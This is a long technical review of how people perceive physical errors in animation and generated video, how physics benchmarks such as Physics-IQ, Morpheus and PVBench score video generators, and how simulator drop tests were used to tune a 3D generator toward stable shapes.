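People often hold false beliefs about how things move. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*, Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues describe a 1980 study by McCloskey and colleagues in which students predicted that a ball leaving a curved tube would keep curving, though it actually travels straight. But a 1992 study by Kaiser and colleagues found that people did well when they watched simulated events instead of reasoning about drawings. So a rater who would draw the wrong path may still recognise it as wrong in a video.

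O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations*, measured how large an error must be before people reject it. In most of the trials, 14 or 15 observers watched one grey sphere strike another and pressed a button to report whether the event looked natural or distorted. They knew that the spheres had equal mass and that there was no gravity or friction. The program distorted the motion after the impact, increasing the distortion when an observer answered "natural" and reducing it when the answer was "distorted". It stopped after eight reversals between increasing and reducing, and the team averaged the distortion at the last four to estimate the level that the observer accepted half the time.

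On average, observers accepted a delay of 60 milliseconds between contact and response, which is about a frame and a half of film. The team modelled the chance of acceptance with a bell-shaped curve. For a distortion of size x and a threshold θ, it amounts to

p(x) = 2^(−(x/θ)²).

On this curve, people accept a 30-millisecond delay 84% of the time and a 120-millisecond delay 6% of the time. O'Sullivan and colleagues caution that the curves are valid only for the simple events they tested.

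Observers noticed some errors more than others of the same size. They accepted much larger errors in the path of the moving ball than in the path of the stationary ball it hit, perhaps because their eyes followed the second ball. They preferred paths that spread too far apart over paths that stayed too close together, and balls that left the collision too fast over balls that left it too slowly. Earlier work by O'Sullivan and Dingliana suggested that a random spin can hide a faulty collision and sometimes looks more plausible than the correct response.

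The preference for excess speed depends on the scene. Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors to human jumps and found that viewers detected added acceleration more easily than added deceleration, and errors in horizontal velocity more easily than errors in vertical velocity. Vicovaro and colleagues recorded an actor throwing a tennis ball, then changed the ball's speed at release without changing the actor's movement. Viewers tolerated large increases but were less tolerant of decreases, especially in underarm throws. Retiming the actor's body to match the ball brought no significant improvement. When a ramp replaced the actor, viewers tolerated decreases in speed more than increases.

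| Scene | Error viewers tolerate more | Error viewers tolerate less | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spheres collide | Too fast afterwards | Too slow afterwards | O'Sullivan and colleagues |
| A person throws a ball | Too fast at release | Too slow at release | Vicovaro and colleagues |
| A ball leaves a ramp | Too slow at release | Too fast at release | Vicovaro and colleagues |
| A person jumps | Added deceleration | Added acceleration | Reitsma and Pollard |

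A generator tuned on human votes could therefore learn to exaggerate speed in some scenes and understate it in others. A squared equation residual penalises errors in both directions equally.

Viewers seem to miss some errors almost completely. In a 2007 study by Majkowska and colleagues, cited by Vicovaro and colleagues, participants were insensitive even to significant changes in the angular momentum of people in midair. Gravity cannot change a body's angular momentum about its own centre of mass, so a simulator given an accurate reconstruction of the body could easily detect such a change, which more votes from the same viewers would not reveal.

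It is unclear how far these thresholds apply to realistic video. *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors* (Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard, 2008) found that people were more sensitive to some errors when the character looked more human. But O'Sullivan and colleagues' observers accepted angular errors almost twice as large with three-dimensional spheres as observers in a 1987 study did with flat discs. The spheres and the display were also larger, so depth may not fully explain the difference.

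### Errors in generated video

Generated clips contain many errors that an animator would never introduce, such as objects that vanish or ice that grows as it melts. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether untrained viewers notice them. The team selected clips with clear physical errors from five generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and mixed them with an equal number of real clips. Sixteen viewers made more than 12,000 judgements of whether a clip looked physically realistic.

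The result is a difference between two percentages:

J = share of real clips judged realistic − share of generated clips judged realistic.

J is 100% if viewers catch every faulty clip and accept every real one, and 0 if they cannot tell the two apart. It ranged across generators from 24.9% to 37.1% for third-person scenes, and from 48.4% to 61.8% for first-person kitchen scenes. If viewers accept 90% of real clips, a J of 30% means they also accept 60% of the faulty ones.

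Zhang and colleagues describe this as reliable detection, and the viewers outperformed the study's vision-language models, the best of which reached 19.1% and 9.8% on the two kinds of scene. But the viewers still accepted many of the clips as realistic, even though they were looking for physical errors and the team had chosen the clips because they contained them. This is partly because the viewers were told to call a clip realistic unless it had a clear fault.

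The team also recruited 90 annotators with science or engineering degrees, who could replay clips in slow motion and mark each error to a tenth of a second. Two annotators examined each clip, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The annotators found at least one error in 83.3% of the outside views and 93.5% of the first-person views. These figures come from all the generated clips rather than the preselected ones, so they do not measure how much more experts notice than ordinary viewers.

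Where people look may explain why they miss some errors. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched five-second clips, half of them real and half made by Veo 3.1. In the first part, participants watched normally and described each clip in a sentence; in the second, they tried to identify the generated clips. One generated clip showed a burning stick popping a balloon while, elsewhere in the frame, a stick on a rotating device turned into two. People who watched normally looked mostly at the burst and then at the debris. Those searching for signs of AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the faulty stick.

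Even during the search, participants were right only 66.4% of the time, and they mistook about 36% of the generated clips for real ones. They were more accurate on clips of physics experiments (70.8%) than on professional footage of nature, food and sport (62.0%). Participants could also use clues such as texture, so these figures measure how well they detected AI video, not how well they detected physical errors. A rater choosing the more appealing of two clips probably watches more like the participants in the first part, with attention on the main event, but Shi and colleagues did not test preference votes.

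### What preference datasets ask

Liu and colleagues chose the prompts for VideoAlign, the dataset of 182,000 pairs behind *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, from eight categories: animals, architecture, food, people, plants, scenes, vehicles and objects. These categories are subjects rather than physical events, so the prompts may include few collisions or falls.

Separate votes on visual quality, motion quality and match to the text are better than one overall choice, but none of the three criteria is physical plausibility. In their presentation slides, Liu and colleagues define motion quality as "smoothness and temporal coherence", although the same slides list non-physical motion first among the faults of current generators. A ball that drifts steadily through the air can meet that definition. When developers add the three scores into a single reward, a gain in visual quality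 can also outweigh a small loss in motion quality.

Asking raters a separate question about physics would reveal the error even if few of them noticed it. In the example of the floating ball, 30% of raters noticed it. Asked which clip is more physically plausible, they would all choose the falling ball, and the other 70% could record a tie. The overall vote favoured the floating ball because the raters who missed the error still voted on looks.

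Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, gave raters a question of this kind. Annotators viewed one clip at a time and marked it pass or fail on physical plausibility, on deformity of the subject and on match to the text. The guidelines for physical plausibility cover the following:

- whether acceleration and inertia look natural
- whether falls, collisions and splashes look realistic
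- whether water, smoke, cloth and other complex materials behave as they should

The team collected labels for 250,000 clips from its own generators and 50,000 from others, including Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0. To train the reward model, it paired clips that passed with clips that failed, even when their prompts differed. It also paired passing clips with each other as ties, so that the model would not score a few of them much higher than the rest.

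When five annotators labelled the same material both ways, they agreed more often on pass-or-fail labels (77% raw agreement) than on comparisons between two clips (55%). Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49 for pass-or-fail labels and 0.35 for comparisons. Even 0.49 indicates only moderate agreement, and pass-or-fail labels don't distinguish a slight error from a severe one, such as a ball that never lands.

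The new labels contained information that VideoAlign's reward model had not learned. On a combined test of physical plausibility and deformity, VideoAlign's model was 54.4% accurate on clips from the same sources as the training set, and the new reward model was 78.5% accurate. On clips from other generators the gap was smaller, 71.6% against 80.1%. Lian and colleagues then used each reward to tune the generator HunyuanVideo. After tuning on VideoAlign's motion score, the generator still produced clips with deformed bodies and violations of physical laws, while tuning on the new reward reduced both. The evidence for fewer violations of physical laws consists of example clips, because the benchmark used for the comparison measures anatomy, clothing and identity.

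The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that people's preferences usually conflict with physical accuracy. Tuning on the new reward raised VideoAlign's motion score from −0.10 to 0.33, whereas tuning directly on that score raised it only to 0.16. In *PhyProbe* (2026), a scorer trained on signs of physical inconsistency, without general preference labels, also performed competitively on benchmarks of overall human preference. If broken physics usually comes with blur or distortion, raters who penalise ugliness will also penalise many physical errors.

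*PhyProbe* also offers a less reassuring interpretation. When physical errors occur alongside visual artefacts, raters may respond to a clip's overall quality instead of its physics, and their ratings may drift as generators improve. The scorer's training material included blur and other visual breakdowns, along with many comparisons between real and generated clips, so it may have learned general quality as well as physics. As visual artefacts become rarer, ratings of overall quality may reveal less about the remaining physical errors.

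### Ratings of clips that hardly move

People can correctly give a nearly motionless clip a high rating for physics. In *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026), annotators graded 439 clips of robots from four generators. They rated physical plausibility from 1 to 4, based only on what the clip showed, such as contact and deformation. A separate yes-or-no label recorded whether the robot completed its task.

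On 30 of the prompts, the generator MAGI had the highest average plausibility, 3.10, but its robots completed only 6.7% of the tasks and often stayed almost still. HunyuanVideo's robots completed 72.4% of the tasks, with an average plausibility of 2.24. The generators differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of motion, but it shows how a developer who used plausibility as the only reward could favour the generator whose robots did the least.

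Learned scorers can make a similar error. *VQ-Insight* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model trained to grade generated video wrote that a clip appeared to be a still frame, yet gave it 69.34 for temporal quality, close to the 72.56 it gave for spatial quality. One example does not show how common this error is. None of these studies independently varied a clip's beauty, amount of motion and physical accuracy, so they do not show how much accuracy people would give up for a better-looking clip.

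### When people want unphysical motion

Animators had reasons to break physical laws long before video generators existed. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a system by Popović and colleagues in which an animator drags a simulated object to its intended final position, and the program adjusts the physical parameters to get it there. A game designer may steer falling objects away from a path that characters need. Vicovaro and colleagues considered sports games, where a studio can save money by adapting one recorded throw to several distances. A perceptual threshold indicates how far an animator can depart from the physics before viewers object.

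A physics reward can penalise a good clip for being in slow motion. If a video plays k times slower than life, every speed in it falls by a factor of k and every acceleration by k². At quarter speed, a falling ball seems to accelerate at about 0.6 metres per second squared instead of 9.8. Comparing the clip with a real-time simulation would show a serious error. The ball's motion would still fit the constant-acceleration equation that Le and colleagues use, since the equation does not include the strength of gravity.

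Under *SoliReward*'s guidelines, a clip of a cartoon character who runs off a cliff and hangs in the air could pass for matching the text, which includes artistic style, but fail on physical plausibility, which refers to real physical principles. A fixed weight on physics would discourage the generator from producing the joke the user asked for. The developer could lower the weight when a prompt calls for stylised action, but the system would then have to tell requests for cartoon physics from requests for cartoons in which things fall normally.

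For entertainment, the case against correcting errors that nobody notices is also strong, but it fails when a machine will learn from the video too. If viewers accept a 60-millisecond delay in a collision, removing it may not benefit them, and the KL budget used to remove it could have gone towards something they do see. But a clip that people find plausible can still show the wrong physics. Milkey and colleagues gave four generators a picture of an ordinary teapot and a prompt saying the tea was as thick as molasses. All four pours looked plausible but did not show this thickness, and one in which the tea ran like water received the highest plausibility rating. Across all the prompts that stated a property the picture did not show, annotators rated 47 clips as mostly or fully plausible, and 34 of those did not follow the stated property.

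A viewer who had not read the prompt would see nothing wrong with the tea, but a robot trained on the clip could learn the wrong way to pour a thick liquid. A simulator might also miss the error, because the motion is correct for water. It can detect the error only if it uses the viscosity from the prompt.

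## Benchmarks: how physical consistency is measured and what the scores show

A benchmark gives every generator the same prompts and scores the clips the same way. Physics benchmarks differ mainly in how they judge whether a clip is correct. Some compare the clip with a recording of the same event, some check it against a law such as conservation of energy, and some have a person or a vision-language model rate it. Each design fails some correct clips and passes some faulty ones. A developer who trains on a physics reward therefore needs a benchmark whose errors differ from the reward's.

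### Comparison with real recordings

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that many developers now use. The researchers filmed 66 experiments on solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. They ran each experiment twice, with cameras on the left, centre and right, which gave 396 eight-second videos. In one experiment, a row of dominoes topples towards a rubber duck that interrupts the chain. The generator receives the first three seconds of a video and has to produce the remaining five. If it accepts only a single image, it receives the last frame of those three seconds. Most generators also receive a written description of the scene.

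A program marks a pixel as moving when its brightness changes enough between frames. Four metrics then compare the generated clip with the real one:

- Spatial IoU compares the places where anything moved at any time.
- Spatiotemporal IoU compares the moving pixels frame by frame, so timing counts too.
- Weighted spatial IoU also compares how much movement each place saw, which separates a swinging pendulum from a ball that passes once.
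- Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the two clips.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. If a real ball and a generated ball each sweep over 1,000 pixels and have 500 in common, the IoU is 500/1,500, or 0.33.

Two real takes of one experiment don't match perfectly, because friction and the moment of release vary slightly. On average, their spatial IoU was 0.678, their spatiotemporal IoU 0.535 and their weighted IoU 0.577. Motamed and colleagues use these values as a ceiling, so a score of 100 means that a generated clip resembles the first take as closely as the second take does. The best of the eight generator versions they tested, VideoPoet with several starting frames, scored 29.5. With one starting frame it scored 20.3, perhaps partly because a single frame doesn't show how fast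 objects are moving.

The team also measured visual realism by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, a real and a generated clip of the same experiment and asking it to pick out the generated one. It succeeded 86.9% of the time with clips from the version of Lumiere that was given several starting frames, but only 55.6% of the time with clips from Sora, which is close to guessing. Sora nevertheless had the lowest Physics-IQ score, 10.0. Across the eight model versions, realism and physical accuracy were not significantly correlated (r = −0.46, p = 0.249).

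This result shows that a realistic look does not guarantee good physics, but it is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With eight data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. In addition, a model rather than a person judged realism. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera views, which reduces the overlap with the recording even when the objects move correctly.

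Physics-IQ has an advantage over the equation residuals that give a motionless ball a good score, because all three of its overlaps are zero when an object should move but nothing in the generated clip does.

### An audit of the recordings and prompts

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) audited the benchmark itself, with two of the benchmark's original authors as advisers. Of the 198 first-take videos that serve as references, it found that 69 (34.8%) had unclear prompts and 59 (29.8%) had recording artefacts. Twenty videos had both problems, so these counts give a total of 108 videos (54.5%), but the paper reports refining 57.6% of the samples.

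Some prompts were wrong. One described a paintbrush rotating on a rotating platform, when only the brush rotated. Others left out information that determines the outcome, such as how fast a tennis ball rolls towards a rubber duck. The artefacts are movements unrelated to the experiment. In several clips of falling objects, for example, the tool that releases the object keeps moving afterwards, and the program counts its pixels along with the object's. Rädsch and colleagues removed such movements by freezing the affected part of the picture, or the whole picture once the experiment had ended.

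They also replaced the scoring formula. Let S, T and W be a generated clip's spatial, spatiotemporal and weighted IoU, E its mean squared error, and S′, T′, W′ and E′ the same quantities for the second real take. The original score uses averages over the whole dataset, written here with a bar:

score = ⅓ · (S̄/S̄′ + T̄/T̄′ + W̄/W̄′) − (Ē − Ē′), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

In this version, some experiments count for more than others. Suppose the two real takes of a chaotic experiment have a spatial IoU of only 0.3. A generated clip that matches the first take equally well earns 0.3/0.678, or 0.44, on that metric. If the takes of a more repeatable experiment overlap by 0.9, an equally good clip earns 1.33. The new formula gives each clip n its own score and its own ceiling:

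sₙ = ¼ · [ min(1, S/S′) + min(1, T/T′) + min(1, W/W′) + min(1, E′/E) ].

The benchmark score is the average of sₙ over all the clips. Suppose a clip has overlaps of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, and the second take has overlaps of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50. The first three terms are then 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. If the squared error is 0.010 for the clip and 0.002 for the second take, the fourth term is 0.2, and averaging the four terms gives the clip a score of 0.325. Pixel error now has a quarter of the weight, whereas in the original it rarely lowered the score by more than a point or two out of 100.

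Rädsch and colleagues tested six generators four times each. The middle column of scores below shows the results with only the artefacts removed. The last column shows the results with the prompts and formula changed as well.

| Generator | Original score | Artefacts removed | Verified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 30.6 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 28.9 | 33.4 |
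| P-Video | 22.5 | 20.6 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 19.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 12.4 | 26.5 |

Every score fell when the artefacts were removed, and Wan 2.2's fell the most. According to the audit, part of Wan's lead came from confounding effects. However, removing the artefacts also raised the spatiotemporal ceiling by about 17%, which accounts for some of the decline in scores.

Wan 2.2 still led after this step and fell to third only with the new prompts, which lowered its score and raised every other generator's. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because it moved the camera less. A Physics-IQ score therefore depends partly on how well a generator follows instructions about filming.

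Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Six generators form 15 pairs. Eleven pairs kept their order and four switched, so tau is (11 − 4)/15, which the audit reports as 0.46. The new formula on its own left the ranking unchanged, so it did not contribute to the switches.

### Checks against conservation laws

A recording shows only one way an event could have unfolded. Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, tested how much this matters by applying the Physics-IQ metrics to pairs of real clips of the same kind of event. The average spatiotemporal IoU was 0.010 for projectiles and 0.021 for collisions, which shows that overlap with a recording can be close to zero even when the physics is perfect. These figures overstate the problem for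 Physics-IQ itself, because its second takes repeat the same set-up, while Tragoudaras and colleagues deliberately varied the launch angles, speeds and masses.

Their benchmark, Morpheus, checks for quantities that should stay constant instead. It contains about 130 recordings of nine kinds of motion, including falls, projectiles, pendulums, springs and collisions. The opening of each recording serves as the prompt, and a program then estimates the motion in the generated clip as follows:

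1. As in *PhysRVG*, a person marks the object, SAM 2 outlines it in every frame, and the centre of the outline gives its position.
2. The distance between its positions one frame before and one frame after, divided by the time between them, gives its velocity.
3. The program combines this velocity with the slope of a straight line fitted to several neighbouring positions, then smooths the result to reduce tracking noise.

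For a falling ball with horizontal velocity vₓ, vertical velocity v_y and height y, the energy per kilogram is

E/m = ½(vₓ² + v_y²) + g·y.

The mass, which a video doesn't show, cancels. A ball dropped from 1 metre has fallen 0.196 metres after 0.2 seconds and is moving at 1.96 metres per second. Its kinetic and potential energy are then 1.92 + 7.89 = 9.81 joules per kilogram, the same total as at the start. The program calculates this total for every frame and converts the standard deviation of the series into a score from 0 to 1, with 1 for a constant series. It does the same for acceleration and horizontal momentum.

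A second score measures how well the path fits the equation of motion. A small neural network learns a curve that stays close to the tracked positions while obeying the equation as far as possible, and the score falls as the gap between the curve and the positions grows.

Morpheus gives a score of zero to clips in which almost nothing moves, because a motionless ball conserves energy perfectly and could otherwise score well. It also gives zero when the object disappears or extra objects appear. More than 45% of the clips from PyramidalFlow and LTX-Video failed these tests, and lack of motion was a major reason. Veo 3 and Kling rarely produced still clips but more often duplicated or lost objects.

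Collisions with the ground are harder to judge because the object should lose some mechanical energy. Suppose a ball falls from 1 metre and rebounds at 0.8 times its landing speed (a coefficient of restitution of 0.8). It lands at 4.43 metres per second, leaves at 3.54 and rises to 0.8² × 1 = 0.64 metres. Its energy per kilogram drops from 9.81 to 6.28 joules, a loss of 36%. A test for constant energy would wrongly penalise a clip of this bounce. Testing only for energy gains would avoid that error, but would also pass a clip in which the ball stops dead when it lands.

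| What the ball does | Energy must stay constant | Energy must not rise | Rebound must reach 0.49–0.81 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebounds to 0.64 m (correct) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stops dead on the ground | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Rebounds to 1.2 m | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Hangs in the air at 1 m | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The last column allows restitutions from 0.7 to 0.9 and gives the right answer each time. But choosing that range requires knowing roughly what the ball and the floor are made of, because a lump of clay, for example, should not bounce at all.

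Morpheus mostly avoids the difficulty. Its bouncing clips run from the first impact to the second, so each shows a single flight, during which energy should be nearly constant. Morpheus also scores energy and the other conserved quantities only over the best quarter of each path. When Tragoudaras and colleagues scored whole paths instead, results typically fell by 0.05 to 0.10, partly because of the moments of impact, and the ranking hardly changed. However, the best-quarter rule means a clip can earn a high score for a short stretch of clean motion even if it goes wrong elsewhere.

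*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of energy check. Where no energy should be lost, the total must stay roughly constant. Where there is friction, it must fall steadily and never rise. A ball that stopped dead would satisfy the friction rule. The tolerances are wide enough that a collision can miss the expected momentum by almost 30% and still receive five points out of five. Some tolerance is unavoidable because the programs that track positions make errors, but full marks therefore don't establish that a clip conserves momentum.

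On Morpheus, real recordings scored 0.96 to 0.99 for the equation of motion and at least 0.90 for the conserved quantities. The best generator, Wan 2.1, reached a combined score of 0.66, but it had the advantage of receiving the last frame of the recording as well as the first. Generators that received several opening frames scored at most 0.59. On 42 clips, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with plausibility ratings from three people.

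### Human and model judges

The motion of fluids, fire and cloth is hard to capture by tracking one point, so many benchmarks rely on judges. *VideoPhy* (2024) trained a vision-language model on human ratings of generated clips so that new generators could be scored without collecting more ratings. On prompts it had not seen, this model beat Gemini's vision model of the time by 15 points at judging physical common sense.

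*VideoPhy-2* (2025) focuses on actions and again combines human judgements with an automatic rater. It also records which physical laws a clip breaks. The rater scores physical common sense from 1 to 5 and judges whether a clip follows a stated physical rule. A clip passes on physics if it scores at least 4 and follows the rule.

Tragoudaras and colleagues ran this rater on their real recordings, all of which should pass. It passed 23.6% of them, compared with 13.9% of the generated clips. It passed every real recording of a falling ball but none of the real projectiles, bouncing balls or collisions. It also judged that 40% of the real sliding books followed the physical rule, compared with 82.8% of the generated ones. The recordings show laboratory equipment, and the rater might do better on the everyday actions its developers built it for. Still, a developer who used it as a reward for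 generating bouncing balls would be relying on a rater that failed every real recording of them.

*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends VBench, a general benchmark of video quality, to 18 abilities in five categories, including physics, common sense and human motion. According to Chen and colleagues, a vision-language model does most of the judging in the physics category by answering questions about mechanics, heat and materials. A separate program matches visual features to check whether a scene keeps the same geometry when the camera moves.

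The original VBench measured the smoothness of motion rather than its physical accuracy, and the two can conflict. *PVBench* includes a smoothness measure that shows why:

smoothness = max(0, 1 − average acceleration/2),

with acceleration estimated from optical flow. A clip in which nothing moves gets full marks. A ball that drifts through the air at constant speed also gets full marks, while a ball that falls correctly loses some because it accelerates. *PVBench* scores the amount of motion separately, which exposes the still clip but not the drifting ball.

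A vision-language model's agreement with human graders depends on which physical property it is grading. Chen and colleagues had ten trained annotators grade each of 375 clips, 15 for each of 25 physical properties. For properties that a program can measure, such as speed or momentum, the rank correlation with the human grades was 0.84 for the program's measurements and 0.14 for the model, which gave the top grade 73.7% of the time. The model agreed with people more closely on properties that were scored only by the model. The correlation was 0.87 when it worked through a list of checks on a material's hardness, transparency, reflections and texture, and 0.84 for heat.

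The model therefore seems able to recognise a wrong material but not a wrong speed. This fits the earlier finding in *PhyMetric* that judges which fail when asked a general question succeed when asked specific ones. The comparison may make the measurements look somewhat better than they are, because the team chose two of the tracking settings by how well the results matched human scores. Measurement also works poorly for some properties, such as object permanence (whether an object still exists after passing out of sight), where the correlation was only 0.13.

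Another way to test judges is with matched pairs of clips, which start the same way before one breaks a physical rule. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs. On one such test, IntPhys2, GPT-4o picked the faulty clip 53.8% of the time and Gemini 1.5 52.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Both models are old, but Qwen3.8-27B, the judge that did so poorly on measurable properties in *PVBench*, is from 2026, so the problem is not limited to old models.

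Internò and colleagues reached 93.3% without a language model. They used networks trained on still images to turn each frame into a list of numbers, then measured how erratically the numbers changed from frame to frame. Smooth change indicates plausible motion. As a reward, this measure would need the same protection against rewarding still video as an equation residual, because the numbers hardly change in a still video.

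### Scores of current generators

The most recent broad comparison is *PVBench*, from October 2026. Chen and colleagues gave six generators 600 prompts and scored each group of abilities from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for clips made from text alone.

| Generator | Following the prompt | Visual quality | Motion and persistence | Mechanics and conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
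| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Wan 2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 58.0 | 51.1 | 22.5 |
| Wan 2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 52.2 | 18.7 |

Seedance 2.5 leads in every column, but its mechanics score is less than half its visual quality score. Wan 2.2 scores almost as high for visual quality but ranks fifth in mechanics. Across the six generators, the rank correlation between visual quality and mechanics is 0.14. This agrees with the Physics-IQ result, though six generators are too few to be conclusive. The rank correlation between mechanics and prompt following is much higher, at 0.77, possibly because a generator has to produce the collision in the prompt before a program can confirm that the momentum is correct.

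Giving a generator a starting picture can make a clip look better without improving its physics. With a starting picture, MiniMax H3 gained 7.1 points for visual quality but lost 5.2 for mechanics. LingBot-Video didn't follow this pattern, gaining 4.3 points for mechanics and almost nothing for visual quality.

The low *PVBench* scores for mechanics do not show how far the generators are from real video, because the published scores cover only generated clips. Physics-IQ and Morpheus both include real clips, which show what a perfect generator could score. In *PVBench*, for instance, every generator got between 1.00 and 1.19 out of 5 for angular velocity. The generators may all be equally bad at rotation, or the program may be unable to measure it. Chen and colleagues plan to add reference motions from physics engines, which would help distinguish these explanations.

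Scores on the original Physics-IQ have risen considerably since 2025. In June 2026, Rädsch and colleagues gave the record as 62.6, and Internò and colleagues reported 64.5 without retraining the generator. Internò and colleagues had MAGI-1, a 24-billion-parameter model, produce several clips for each prompt and kept the one whose image features changed most smoothly. Without this selection, MAGI-1 scored 50.0. A score in the sixties can therefore depend on selecting among clips, and comparing such a score with that of a generator alone would be misleading.

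Scores for commercial generators can also go out of date while the product's name stays the same. In October 2025, shortly after its release, Sora 2 scored 42.8 on Physics-IQ with the original prompts. It scored 13.5 in December and averaged 12.7 in April 2026. The October and December figures come from single runs, but the repeated runs in April differed by less than one point on average, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Rädsch and colleagues do not identify the cause.

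### When the metric becomes a reward

Developers now optimise for Physics-IQ as well as testing with it. A public challenge in 2025 ranked entries by their Physics-IQ scores, and Rädsch and colleagues list several methods designed or evaluated with the benchmark, including some that directly optimise performance on its task. Training or selecting on a metric makes it less informative, even if nobody cheats and the metric was accurate beforehand.

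Gao and colleagues analysed a case where a score is true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, only half of any gain in the score is real. For example, if a developer keeps the highest-scoring of several clips for each prompt and the benchmark score rises by 2 points, true quality rises by only 1 point on average. The rest of the gain comes from selecting clips whose errors happened to raise their scores. A second benchmark with unrelated errors would show the true gain of 1 point.

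This example assumes that errors are random. Training can do more damage when an error follows a pattern that the generator can learn. In the uncorrected Physics-IQ recordings, the release tool moves away after dropping the ball, so a generated clip that shows this movement gets a higher overlap score. A generator trained on that score could raise it by learning how the tool moves, without getting better at showing how the ball falls. Such an artefact shifts all generators' scores a little before training, but may account for much of one generator's lead afterwards.

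The reward in *PhysRVG* and the scores in Morpheus both depend on SAM 2's outlines, so Morpheus may miss errors in the reward. If SAM 2 places the centre of a blurred ball too low, a generator could learn to produce blur that makes the measured path look right, and its Morpheus score might improve too. Human raters would not share that error, but they can miss others, such as changes in angular momentum. A stronger test of a generator trained on tracked positions would combine human ratings with measurements from a different tracker, on events not used in training.

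## Experiments that run a simulator on generated objects and bodies

In Direct Simulation Optimization (DSO), Li and colleagues used simulator tests to tune the image-to-3D generator TRELLIS to make objects that stand up. *PhyMotion* used simulator tests to tune video generators to show people moving in ways a real body could. Neither added a preference reward, so any change in appearance was a side effect of training on physics.

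### Training a 3D generator on a drop test

Li and colleagues began with about 13,000 digital models from Objaverse, a public collection. They chose people, animals and everyday items, many of which are two-legged or slender and therefore hard to balance, and left out models that could not stand. They rendered six pictures of each model and used TRELLIS to generate four shapes from each picture. The resulting 312,000 shapes went through the MuJoCo drop test, with its 20-degree limit on tilt. The team then adjusted only the network that produces the coarse geometry, which mostly determines stability.

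They trained one copy of the generator with DPO, on pairs of a stable and an unstable shape made from the same picture. They trained another with a method of their own, direct reward optimization (DRO), which does not need pairs. DRO starts from the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

o(x) = β·log( p\*(x)/p₀(x) ) + β·log Z,

where o(x) is the label of shape x, 1 for stable and 0 for unstable. Training could try to close the gap between the two sides, but Z is impractical to compute. The team's solution relies on the fact that only the order of the labels matters. They replace 1 and 0 with two numbers so far apart that training ends before the right-hand side reaches either. The right-hand side is then always too low for a stable shape and too high for an unstable one, so training needs to know only which way to push. Z does not depend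 on the tuned network and drops out. After the same substitution of prediction errors that DPO uses, the loss is

average of w(t)·(2o − 1)·(prediction error)²,

where w(t) sets how much each noise level counts. For a stable shape the factor 2o − 1 is 1, so training reduces the error. For an unstable shape it is −1, so training increases the error and makes the shape less likely.

The test set had 65 other Objaverse models, with 12 pictures of each. The team also fine-tuned TRELLIS in the ordinary way on only the shapes that had passed the drop test.

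| Generator | Stable shapes | Average final tilt |
|---|---|---|
| TRELLIS | 85.1% | 14.1° |
| Fine-tuned on stable shapes only | 89.5% | 10.2° |
| Tuned with DPO | 95.1% | 5.4° |
| Tuned with DRO | 99.0% | 1.9° |

Fine-tuning on stable shapes removed about 30% of the failures, while DPO removed 67% and DRO 93%, probably because DPO and DRO also learn from shapes that fall. An example of a standing goose contains thousands of details, and nothing in it indicates that the position of the feet is the one that matters for stability.

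The method doesn't need much data or any human-made 3D models. With DPO, training on a sixteenth of the shapes gave results comparable to training on the full set. When Li and colleagues replaced the Objaverse pictures with ones from an image generator, stability still reached 93.5% with DPO and 97.6% with DRO.

Stability improved less for more difficult objects. The share of stable shapes rose from 67.5% to 85.0% for those generated from 30 photographs of alarm clocks, and from 44.4% to 58.1% for those generated from 30 photographs of motorcycles on kickstands.

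The size of the gain also depends on the simulator. In the same test run in Isaac Gym, another simulator, 97.3% of the shapes from the original TRELLIS stood, compared with 99.6% after DRO training. The training had used only MuJoCo, so the improvement carried over, but far fewer of the original TRELLIS shapes failed to stand in Isaac Gym than in MuJoCo.

### Why stability did not cost accuracy

Li and colleagues checked accuracy by comparing each generated shape with the original model. The Chamfer distance is the average distance from points on each surface to the nearest point on the other, so lower is better. The F-score combines the shares of points on each surface that lie close to the other, so higher is better. DPO lowered the Chamfer distance from 0.0485 to 0.0480 and raised the F-score from 73.1 to 73.6. These figures are more reliable than those for DRO and ordinary fine-tuning,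 which have identical scores on both measures in the published tables even though Li and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning as more accurate in the text.

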